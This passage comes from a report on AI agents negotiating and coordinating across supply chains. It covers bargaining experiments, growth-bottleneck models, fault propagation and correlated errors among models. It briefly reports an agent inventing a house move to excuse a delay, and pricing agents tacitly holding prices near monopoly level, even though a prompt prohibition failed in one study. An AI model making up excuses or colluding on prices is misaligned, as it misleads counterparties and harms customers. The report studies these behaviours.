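Participants with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

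The people with the weaker model, Haiku, mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, while people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of 28 participants who had each model once, 17 preferred their result with Opus and 11 preferred their result with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. A company would also have trouble noticing that its agent was weaker, because an invoice doesn't show what a better agent would have paid. It could compare two models by giving them the same negotiations in simulation.

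Project Deal tested only part of the purchase in the table. Everybody worked for one company, which assigned the agents, so there was no doubt about their identity or authority. The sums were small, and anybody who broke a promise would have seen the other party at work. The agents still made some odd mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard that he already had, and another explained a delay by claiming to have just moved house. That story was harmless between colleagues, but if a foundry's agent invented a reason for a late delivery, other firms could change their schedules in response.

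Anthropic says that legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". That may be overstated for companies, since PYMNTS reported that the terms Walmart's and Maersk's negotiating chatbots reach are binding. But a deal is easier to defend if a person accepted the chatbot's terms than if no person saw them.

### Contracts between companies

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the purchase of castings, with 9,840 simulated negotiations in which one model sold to another. The seller's cost was 30 per unit and the retail price was 60. The buyer knew whether demand would be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), but the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. The two models had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

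The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and obtained about 95% of the maximum joint profit. This is a good result, but agreeing was always the right choice, because every negotiation offered both sides a profit and neither had another firm to turn to. The agents took about three rounds, compared with 1.25 for the theoretical benchmark. If each extra round is costly, the delay removes much of the gain, but rounds between agents take seconds, and Liang and Xu treat that loss as a stress test.

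The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. An ordinary program could catch many of these contracts. For example, if each unit costs the seller 30, then 40 units cost 1,200, and the program would block any payment below that. The buyer's side is harder to check because its profit depends on demand.

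The split of profit between buyer and seller depended heavily on which company made the model. When a model negotiated with a copy of itself, the buyer received on average 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Within OpenAI's family, the stronger model got the better deal, as in Project Deal. But Alibaba's strongest model, though highly capable, was the worst seller against other companies' models and kept only 27% of the profit. A foundry that chose its agent from a general ranking of models could therefore end up with a poor negotiator.

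Agents may also settle too easily. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models spent a simulated year buying stock, and only 73 of 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. No model bargained prices down to the supplier's lowest acceptable level. On a scale where accepting the opening quote scores 0.5, the models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8. They also bought least from the suppliers that conceded least. That may be sensible when other suppliers sell the same goods, but it doesn't help a buyer who needs a part that only two foundries can cast.

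Both tests cover offers and agreement, but not what happens when a delivery is faulty, such as when six casings crack. Two companies could test this cheaply with last year's orders. Their agents would negotiate copies of 100 orders, some with an expired mandate, an ambiguous date or a faulty delivery. People from each company would then separately write down what they thought the agents had agreed. Any orders on which the two accounts differed would show where the protocols and the contract needed work.

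### When bargaining becomes cheap

Liang and Xu point out that automation can let a firm bargain with suppliers it couldn't afford to negotiate with one by one. The 1,200 small orders that the pump maker's agent sends each month average $750. A 5% saving on an average order is $37.50, which wouldn't pay for an hour of a buyer's time. An agent might negotiate each order for a few cents, and the savings on all of them would total $45,000 a month.

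But most of that $45,000 would come out of the suppliers' profits, and it would shrink if they deployed good agents too. The gain to the economy as a whole comes from agreements that nobody would otherwise have made. Suppose three pump makers each need a few casings in the same unusual alloy. They could share one melt, but only after agreeing who pays if one of them cancels. If working that out takes two weeks of meetings, they will order separately. If agents could settle it in an afternoon, sharing the melt would make better use of the furnace, which is the sort of benefit a deployment cascade would need.

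When agents make it easy to request quotes, buyers can also waste sellers' time. Suppose ten pump makers each want one batch of castings. Each used to ask four foundries for quotes, but now their agents ask all 40. The foundries receive 400 requests instead of 40 for the same ten orders, and a given quote's chance of winning falls from one in four to one in 40. If a proper quote takes an engineer three hours, the work per order won rises from 12 hours to 120. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026) studies how many negotiations a buyer should start, because each one uses up the seller's attention and near-simultaneous agreements can leave the buyer with several commitments for one purchase, so that a pump maker that needs 40 casings could end up with 80.

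Each foundry would now receive ten requests on average instead of one, and answering them all would take 30 hours instead of three. It might ignore most requests, charge for quotes or deploy an agent to answer them. If many foundries deployed agents, the first half of the consultant's claim could come true, because deployment would have spread from pump makers to foundries with R well above 1. But the agents would be handling the extra requests, and castings would take as long as before.

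The two sides of this dispute disagree mainly about whether sellers' attention will stay scarce. If an agent can prepare a sound quote from a drawing, 400 requests are harmless and buyers can compare more offers. If each quote still needs an engineer, that many requests hurt everybody, including the pump makers. Agents can probably already prepare sound quotes for standard bolts, but quotes for a difficult casting may need an engineer for some time.

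### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers' agents might also keep prices high without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested for this with cheap models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a Flash model from DeepSeek. Four firms, each run by one model, set prices for similar products over 200 rounds. Each saw all the firms' recent prices and was instructed to maximise its own long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperating or undercutting.

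A unit cost 1.00 to make. If each firm did the best it could given the others' prices, all would charge 1.33. Firms acting together as a monopoly would charge 2.05. Lee measures collusion as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under monopoly. High prices are hard to sustain in this market, because one firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round.

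| Firms in the market | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

These figures are averages over the last 50 rounds of each of 20 runs. GPT's figure is negative because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because competition was fierce. Buyers paid most in the market with the lowest index, so an authority that watched only profits would have missed the high prices.

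Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. Prices were low in markets where one firm used each of the four models, but markets combining Gemini and Claude came closest to monopoly prices. Lee reports that only the four-model market was significantly less collusive than the unmixed markets, and no difference remained significant at the usual threshold after he corrected for testing seven mixtures.

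"Collusion" may also not be the right word. In the usual theory, firms keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts them. After the first 30 rounds, the Gemini and Claude agents cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, every firm stayed at its opening price of 3.00, earned less than half the competitive profit and described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Much of the effect may therefore be inertia, which a determined rival could exploit. Until one did, customers would pay the same high price whether the cause was inertia or collusion.

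Instructions might prevent collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling the agents to avoid it brought prices down almost to cost. But Lee cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) in which a prohibition in the prompt failed and outside enforcement worked. In the second experiment, firms chose quantities instead of prices, which may explain the difference. Relying on an instruction in the prompt without testing it on the models and market in question would be unwise. Competition law may not help much either, because a violation generally requires an agreement, and these agents never made one.

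Older pricing software appears to have had a similar effect in real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did. Petrol stations can see their rivals' prices, but foundries usually quote in private and may deal with a given customer only a few times a year, so their agents would find it much harder to settle on a high price. The pump maker could accidentally make this easier if its agent showed every foundry the others' quotes to seek a discount, because the foundries' agents would then have the table of prices that Lee's agents had.

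## Looking for the steps that would hold a deployment cascade back

Suppose the agents work well together inside the pump maker, deal sensibly with the foundry's agents, and get the authority they need from the board. A deployment cascade also requires faster output, but every new pump still has to pass through a machine shop and a certification laboratory where the agents do none of the work.

### From 52 weeks to 34

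The third column below shows what happens if agents cut design from 12 weeks to 2, sourcing from 8 to 1, and shipping and installation from 4 to 3. The figures are invented.

| Step | Weeks now | With agents | If fabrication and certification also take half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Sourcing | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Tooling and fabrication | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Certification | 8 | 8 | 4 |
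| Shipping and installation | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 52 | 34 | 20 |

Design is now six times as fast and sourcing eight times as fast, but a new pump reaches the customer only about 1.5 times as fast, in 34 weeks instead of 52. Better agents would add little, because the pump would still take 31 weeks if design and sourcing were instant. Instant shipping would cut that to 28 weeks, and better agents would not reduce it further.

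Halving fabrication time would save ten weeks, whereas making the already fast design and sourcing instant would save three. Faster fabrication alone would bring the total to 24 weeks, a 2.2-fold gain, and faster certification alone would bring it to 30. With both, the pump would take 20 weeks, a 2.6-fold gain.

Whether agents could achieve this depends on how those weeks are spent. If castings wait for a free machine for most of the 20 weeks, an agent that plans the shop's schedule might well halve the time, but if the machines are cutting metal throughout, the company needs more machines. Certification might consist of three weeks of paperwork and five of pressure tests. Agents could do the paperwork in a day or two, but to save a fourth week they would have to shorten the tests, perhaps by designing pumps that rarely need retesting.

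The table also assumes that each new pump has the machine shop to itself. Suppose the shop can take on five new products a year, and the designers, who used to finish five, now finish eight. After a year, three designs are waiting, and the next one will wait about 31 weeks for its turn. It will take 65 weeks to reach the customer, longer than it would have taken before the company had agents.

An assessor can therefore look for bottlenecks by checking where work piles up and where prices rise. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. If foundries raise their prices after the pump makers deploy agents, casting is probably the bottleneck.

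A queue can also speed up deployment, because it gives the machine shop's manager a good reason to buy a scheduling agent. But if her machines already run day and night, she needs another milling machine instead, and the cascade is delayed until she has it.

### The weak-link formula

Economists use a formula for production in which every step matters and no step can fully replace another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply it to the whole American economy. With weights that add up to 1, it is

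Y = (a₁X₁ʳ + a₂X₂ʳ + … + aₙXₙʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is total output, and n is the number of steps. X₁ is the amount of work done at step 1, and a₁ is the weight of that step, which is larger for more important steps. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one step can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, more of one step can't make up for less of another at all, so total output is only as large as the weakest step allows.

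When σ is between 0 and 1, r is negative, so X₁ʳ shrinks toward zero as X₁ grows without limit, and step 1 drops out of the sum. The other terms remain, so total output stays finite however good the company becomes at step 1.

The lead-time table is the special case where σ = 0.5, so r is −1 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(a₁/X₁ + … + aₙ/Xₙ). If each weight is the step's share of the original 52 weeks and each X is how many times faster the step has become, the sum in brackets is 34/52 and Y is 1.5, as before.

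Jones gives the example of a chain with 20 links, 17 of which become infinitely strong. If the links have equal weight and each starts at 1, then 17 of the 20 terms vanish and output rises by a factor of

(20/3)^(σ/(1 − σ)).

This limit is about 6.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.3 and 1.6 at 0.2. At 1 or above, there is no limit. The consultant and the risk officer could agree about which 17 steps agents will take over and still disagree about whether output will rise by 60% or nearly sevenfold.

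σ is hard to measure. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for labour. Most of the estimates in those studies fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits because the estimates include the effect of firms handing whole tasks over to machines. They also point out that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. This is what one would expect if σ is below 1, since an input's share of spending then falls as it gets cheaper, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 0.2 and 0.5.

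*Comment on Barnett (2025)* also objects that a current aggregate elasticity isn't enough to show whether a bottleneck exists. The pump maker might find substitutes for most of what it buys but have none for a pressure certificate. Elasticity also depends on the period. This month, better drawings can't replace a missing casting, so σ is close to zero, but over five years the designers could develop a pump with half as many castings.

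### Fast automation with slow growth

Jones and Tonetti use official figures on output, labour and capital for American private business from 1950 to 2023 and for five industries. Because there are no statistics on how many tasks machines do, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 tasks that were essential to a sector both in 1950 and today, and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

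Jones and Tonetti infer from this that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if machines had never moved beyond the tasks they did in 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. The old machines would have kept improving, but the tasks left to people would have held back output. For the pump maker, this suggests that using agents in a new step is worth more than perfecting the agents in design.

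The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast machines took over tasks. If the true rate was half the estimate, machines' minimum advantage over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. The paper's January 2026 version called this measurement the "weak link" in the results, and the March version still warns that the numbers may change.

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Output pays for research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output again. They run this model in two ways:

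- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Infinite income is a sign that the model leaves out a limit on growth, such as land or energy. The fast version also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are not realistic forecasts. Jones's slides from May 2026 have slightly higher growth in both versions.

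In the slow version, it makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or leave 3% to people forever. Someone assessing the consultant's claim, which extends only to about 2030, therefore doesn't need to settle what AI will ultimately be able to do.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises a journal article by Jones, gives another of his calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs, output would rise by 19% at an elasticity of 0.2 and double at an elasticity of 0.5.

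Jones points out that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its harms sooner, because damage to a single link can have very serious consequences. A shortage of milling machines would slow the consultant's cascade but would not stop an order for six hundred useless seals.

### Factories that build factories

In these forecasts, people still do some of the steps for decades. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, considers what would happen if AI could direct all physical work and eventually do it with robots, and describes three stages.

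In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and advising them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They get a factor of two from bringing ordinary workers closer to the best ones, three from better-run firms, and two from office workers moving into manual jobs. If the first factor applied to the pump maker's machine shop, fabrication would take the ten weeks in the last column of the table, without robots. But the best firms may be ahead partly because they have better machines or easier products, which advice can't transfer.

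In the second stage, robots build more robots and the factories that make them. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots could double in about a year. Each year, American manufacturing produces value equal to about half of its physical capital. If all of that value could become new factories and equipment, doubling the stock would take about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. They acknowledge that this calculation is rough. Manufacturing's output includes goods such as breakfast cereal, and a cereal plant can't easily switch to making machine tools. The third stage, microscopic machines that double in days or weeks, is too remote to help judge the pump industry.

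Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure from better data. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with the equipment and buildings each one held, to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and it reinvested all its output. Output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would hardly change the result.

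Today's economy grows much more slowly because it lacks the workers to staff extra factories, so people consume about four-fifths of its output. The change wouldn't be immediate even in Binder's scenario, where electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time because power stations need so much capital.

All of this depends on AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, and Binder says that current systems are not close to this. His calculation is good evidence about what could happen once industry no longer needs human labour, but not that industry will reach that point by 2030. It also concerns how much is produced, not how long each product takes to make. Doubling the number of machine shops could double the output of pumps, but each pump might still spend 20 weeks in a shop.

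Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model if machines can do every task. The two sides mostly disagree about how long the last few tasks will take to automate and how much those tasks will hold back growth in the meantime.

### The last few tasks

Binder has a good reply to the claim that a few human tasks would hold everything back. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour.

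The example of the 17 unlimited links assumes that everybody stays in their old job. Suppose instead that people originally did all 20 steps, with equal numbers at each, and that everybody now moves to the remaining three. Each of those steps gets 20/3 times as many workers. Under the weak-link formula with an elasticity (σ) of 0.2, output rises to 10.7 times its original level, compared with 1.6 times if nobody moves. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to 44 times, compared with 6.7. Moving the workers therefore changes output more than raising σ from 0.2 to 0.5 does.

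But workers can't move that freely. The pump maker's buyers can't start machining casings next month, and the shop has no spare machines. The smaller figures are a better guide to the first year or two. The larger ones might apply over decades, after people have retrained and companies have built new workshops.

Jones and Tonetti's growth forecasts already let workers move between tasks. Their slow and fast versions both set σ at 0.3 and differ mainly in how quickly machines improve and take over tasks. The blog Bayesian Investor, which replied to them in July 2026, disagrees most strongly about this speed. It predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It also argues that the historical data, which stop in 2017 for several industries, end too early to show the effect of AI that can transfer what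 it learns between tasks.

Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after a well-known robot race in 2005. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Negotiation seems less certain to stay with people, since agents already negotiate simple contracts well in simulation, though a delicate deal usually depends on things the simulations left out.

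Sources also disagree about why forecasts differ. Bayesian Investor attributes nearly all of its dispute with Jones and Tonetti to the date when capable robots arrive. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, however, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed experts and found that disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI would progress. It makes sense to ask forecasters about each separately, because a consultant who expects excellent agents by 2028 may never have thought about physical equipment such as milling machines.

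### Is the list of tasks fixed?

Jones and Tonetti assume that production always requires the same tasks. They treat ploughing with a tractor, a new procedure for an old task, as an improvement in the machines that do that task. They made this assumption partly for simplicity, but they also note that adding tasks to a chain of weak links could easily reduce output, because each new task can hold up the rest.

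Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model's related assumption that a single stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks. Companies have strong incentives to aim their research at bottlenecks. If one type of casting is delaying ten pump makers, an inventor who finds a way to do without it can become rich. Coey also suggests modelling AI as digital workers whose numbers can grow with investment, and letting people and machines work together on a task instead of one replacing the other. These changes could all make growth faster but, as Coey concedes, nobody can say by how much until somebody builds the model.

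Agents can also add steps to the list by creating new work, such as checking their output, deciding how much they may spend and answering ten times as many requests for quotes. If sourcing fell from eight weeks to one but each order then needed three weeks of legal review, the net saving would be four weeks instead of seven. The pump maker should therefore draw up a new table of its steps after deployment, not just update the numbers in the old one.

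### Routes around a bottleneck

In *The Bypass Principle*, published by AI Prospects, the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people who look at bottlenecks one by one will underestimate AI, because companies will often find ways around them. He argues that forecasters give an obstacle too much weight because it is concrete and easy to see, while the route around it may not exist yet.

The argument depends on implementation capacity, which Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published on AI Prospects, defines as the ability to take complex systems from design to adaptation at scale. If AI improves every stage, a company can ease a bottleneck at one stage by changing what happens at another.

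For the pump maker, this could happen in several ways. The design agent could produce a pump that fits the company's existing moulds and so needs almost no new tooling. It could build the certification rules into the design from the start. If the foundry refuses to change, the company could switch to a faster one. Drexler expects switching to be fairly easy because customers care about what a supplier takes in and delivers, not how it organises the work. If no foundry is fast enough, the pump maker could cast its own metal.

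A bypass often has a bottleneck of its own. Suppose the company prints its casings in metal, which cuts tooling and fabrication from 20 weeks to 8. The certification laboratory has little experience with printed casings, so it runs extra tests and takes 14 weeks instead of 8. The new pump takes 28 weeks instead of 34, but half of that time is now certification, so the next improvement depends on a laboratory that the company doesn't control.

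AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* applies the idea to factories. Drexler expects specialised machines, rather than humanoid robots, to do most manufacturing. If a device that makes one motion costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, a chain of such devices produces a thousand times as much per dollar. Designing all those devices is expensive, but AI could make it cheap. Specialised machines are plausible for seals and bolts, which factories make by the million. They don't help much with heavy pumps, if only a few hundred are sold a year, because most of the machines would stand idle.

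Drexler argues persuasively that a list of today's obstacles isn't a forecast. But he gives no rates or dates, and he doesn't say how to recognise an obstacle that can't be bypassed. For example, a company that needs a certificate from one accredited laboratory may have to wait. When someone claims that agents will bypass a bottleneck, an assessor should ask which route they will take, what it will cost, whose permission it needs and where work will pile up next.

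### What happened in software

Software is a favourable test for the optimists because making it requires no heavy equipment such as furnaces, and programmers adopted AI early. If faster work at one step easily led to more finished products, we should see it in software.

So far, AI's productivity gains have shrunk a great deal before reaching the finished product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. Releases are closer to useful output than lines of code are, but a program contributes very little if nobody downloads it.

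These figures fit the weak-link formula, but they don't determine the elasticity, σ. With coding 2.8 times as fast and releases up by a factor of 1.3, σ could be 0.5 if coding makes up about 36% of the work, or 0.2 if it makes up about 66%. These pairs are only illustrations, since the 180% increase is a maximum. To estimate σ for its own software, a company would first need to know how its programmers divided their time before they had AI.

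The title of a July 2026 paper by He and colleagues, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, names one likely bottleneck. Suppose a team's reviewers can approve 100 changes a week and its programmers used to write 80. If the programmers now write 2.8 times as many, 224 changes arrive each week, but the reviewers can still approve only 100. The team's output rises by 25%, the queue grows by 124 changes a week, and an even faster coding agent would not raise output further.

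Reviewers aren't necessarily a permanent limit. In the port of Bun, the old program provided a test of the new one, which is the kind of bypass Drexler has in mind. The pump maker could do something similar when it redesigns an existing pump, but less so when it enters a new market, because a new product has no old version to compare it with.

Older data suggest that the speed of automation is a poor guide to growth in output unless one also knows how quickly the machines themselves are improving. In Jones and Tonetti's figures for 1987 to 2017, machines took over 3.2% of the remaining human tasks a year in publishing, the industry that includes software, nearly twice the rate in private business as a whole. But productivity in publishing grew by only 1.8% a year, against 1.2% for private business since 1950. In computer manufacturing, machines took over tasks only somewhat faster than in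 publishing, at 4.2% a year, but productivity grew by 12.8% a year.

Better AI could still produce a sudden jump. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over several neighbouring steps at once, with no person in between. In the model, gains don't rise in proportion to AI quality, so a modest improvement can produce a large gain if it closes a gap in the chain. The paper also finds that AI is more likely to carry out a step if it already carries out the one next to it. In the pump maker's case, design and sourcing are neighbours, but fabrication and certification separate them from shipping.

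### Whether success is causing the next deployment

If the bottlenecks ease and agents appear in one industry after another, the cause could be the pump makers' success or a cheaper model. Adoption surveys can't show which, because they don't record who sells to whom, but more detailed records could.

| What to check | If the pump makers' success is the cause | If cheaper models are the cause |
|---|---|---|
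| When foundries deploy | Some months after their own customers | Soon after a price cut, whoever their customers are |
| Which foundries deploy first | Those that sell most to pump makers with agents | Those with the most money and technical staff |
| What the agents do | Work that the customers' agents have increased, such as answering requests for quotes | Whatever the new model does cheaply |
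| What happens when a pump maker gives up its agents | Its suppliers delay or cancel their own plans | Its suppliers carry on |

The last row is especially useful because it describes an effect that cheaper models wouldn't cause. If two pump makers abandon their agents after a bad year and only their suppliers lose interest, that is fairly strong evidence of a causal link. An assessor should also check whether castings arrive sooner afterwards.

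Using a comparison group can move the estimate of R from above the threshold of 1 to below it. Suppose five of the ten pump makers deploy agents, and 12 of the 20 foundries that sell mainly to those five follow within 18 months. Dividing 12 by 5 gives an R of 2.4. But 8 of the 20 foundries that sell mainly to the other five pump makers also deploy agents in the same period. If eight of the first 20 foundries would likewise have deployed anyway, the pump makers caused only four deployments, and R is 0.8.

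With only 20 foundries in each group, a difference of 12 to 8 could easily be chance, and the true R could be zero. R could also be higher than 0.8, because foundries in the comparison group may have deployed agents after hearing about the successful pump makers at a trade fair. Repeating the comparison in several industries would reduce the role of chance. It would also help to ask each foundry's manager, in the week she signs the contract, why she bought the agent. She will still know then whether the reason was the backlog of requests or the new price, but three years later she may remember the purchase as part of a strategy.

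## Estimating how far a failure would spread

To judge how far a fault such as a wrong diameter would spread, an assessor needs to know how readily agents pass faults to one another and what could make many of them fail at once.

### The spread matrix

A single R is enough if every agent passes on faults at about the same rate. The pump maker's agents don't, because most of what the design agent records ends up in a purchase order and little of it goes straight to logistics. The table uses invented figures to show how many faulty decisions one fault directly causes elsewhere, on average.

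| One fault in | causes in design | causes in procurement | causes in logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Procurement | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Logistics | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Suppose the design agent makes one mistake. On average, it directly causes 0.6 faults in procurement and 0.1 in logistics, or 0.7 in all. The 0.6 procurement faults then cause 0.12 in design (0.6 × 0.2) and 0.3 in logistics (0.6 × 0.5). The 0.1 logistics faults cause 0.01 in design and 0.04 in procurement. The second round has 0.47 faults in total, the third has 0.27 and the fourth 0.18.

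The ratio between one round and the next varies at first but settles at about 0.63. Mathematicians call this number the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, and it does the job of R, with the same threshold of 1, when there are several kinds of agent. For this matrix it is the largest solution of

λ³ − 0.33λ − 0.038 = 0.

The 0.33 comes from loops between two agents, such as 0.6 × 0.2 for design and procurement, and the 0.038 comes from loops through all three. If the agents passed work in only one direction, both numbers and the eigenvalue would be zero. A fault could still do damage as it moved down the chain, but it would stop at the end.

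To find the total damage, let D, P and L be the number of faulty decisions that follow from one fault in design, procurement and logistics, counting the fault itself. Then

D = 1 + 0.6P + 0.1L
P = 1 + 0.2D + 0.5L
L = 1 + 0.1D + 0.4P.

The solution is about 2.9 for design, 2.8 for procurement and 2.4 for logistics. If every entry doubled, perhaps because faults lasted twice as long before anyone corrected them, the eigenvalue would be about 1.25, and faults could grow until somebody intervened.

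The company can also use the matrix to decide which link to check. Halving the entry from design to procurement cuts the total for a design fault from 2.9 to 2.0 and the eigenvalue to 0.56. Halving the entry from procurement to logistics cuts that total only to 2.4 but lowers the eigenvalue further, to 0.52, because procurement and logistics form the strongest loop. If the company worries mostly about bad drawings, it should check what design sends to procurement, even though checking the other link would leave more room for the entries to rise before faults could grow.

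### When many agents fail on the same day

A fault in something the agents share needs a separate calculation. Suppose 100 firms each run a procurement agent, and each agent fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails per day, and ten or more fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years.

Now suppose the agents all run on one model, and on one day in a thousand a bad update makes every one of them fail. A day with at least ten failures becomes over ten thousand times more likely. But each agent's failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.1%, so a firm that watches only its own agent would hardly notice. Two years of records might not reveal the risk either, since there is a 48% chance (0.999⁷³⁰) that no bad update occurred in that time.

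Faults from a common cause can also spread. If the update causes one procurement fault at each of the 100 firms, and each firm's agents are linked as in the table, the expected total is about 280 faulty decisions.

A shared model could still be the better choice. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, caution against condemning shared algorithms on a quick analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Suppose the shared model halves each agent's independent failures to 0.5% of days. The 100 firms then average about 0.6 failures a day instead of one, counting the shared fault, but about once every three years all their procurement agents fail on the same day. If a hundred simultaneous failures cost a hundred times as much as one, the shared model is better. If they exhaust the stock of seals and the spare capacity at every foundry, they could cost far more,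 and a mixture of models might be worth the extra everyday mistakes.

### How often language models make the same mistake

A mixture of models helps only if they fail on different occasions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which Reid and colleagues cited, compared more than 350 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. The 60% agreement on wrong answers came from one set, where wrong answers picked at random would have agreed 33% of the time. On the other set, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Wrong answers overlapped more among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when different companies made them. A firm that buys the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

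The same work includes a simulated job market in which 20 firms each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Not all of this gap is error, since some of those applicants were probably weak and any sensible firm would have rejected them. But a foundry could similarly lose ten customers at once if their procurement agents all misread the same certificate.

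Newer models haven't solved the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, this means that both are wrong about 5% of the time instead of 0.64%. Hossain and colleagues convert the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges,

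n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.56, the three judges are worth about 1.4. Adding five weaker models to a group of six strong ones raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was still slightly more accurate than a vote of all eleven (93.3% against 91.5%), so extra independence doesn't always make up for weaker judgement.

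Comparing models in pairs can also miss the worst case, in which they all fail together. Suppose three agents each fail on half of all days, and any two of them fail together on a quarter of days, just as independent agents would. These pairwise figures would be the same whether all three failed together on a quarter of days or never did. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from their pairwise overlap. No vote among the models could correct those answers. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%.

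A majority vote can even be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

The overlap varies greatly with the task. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini were almost unrelated across 62 tasks (correlation 0.12). In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which covers forecasts of 568 events, their errors had a correlation of 0.74. Events that surprised everybody could explain part of that correlation, though the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The pump maker should therefore measure overlap on its own drawings and orders before paying for a second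 model.

### The CrowdStrike outage

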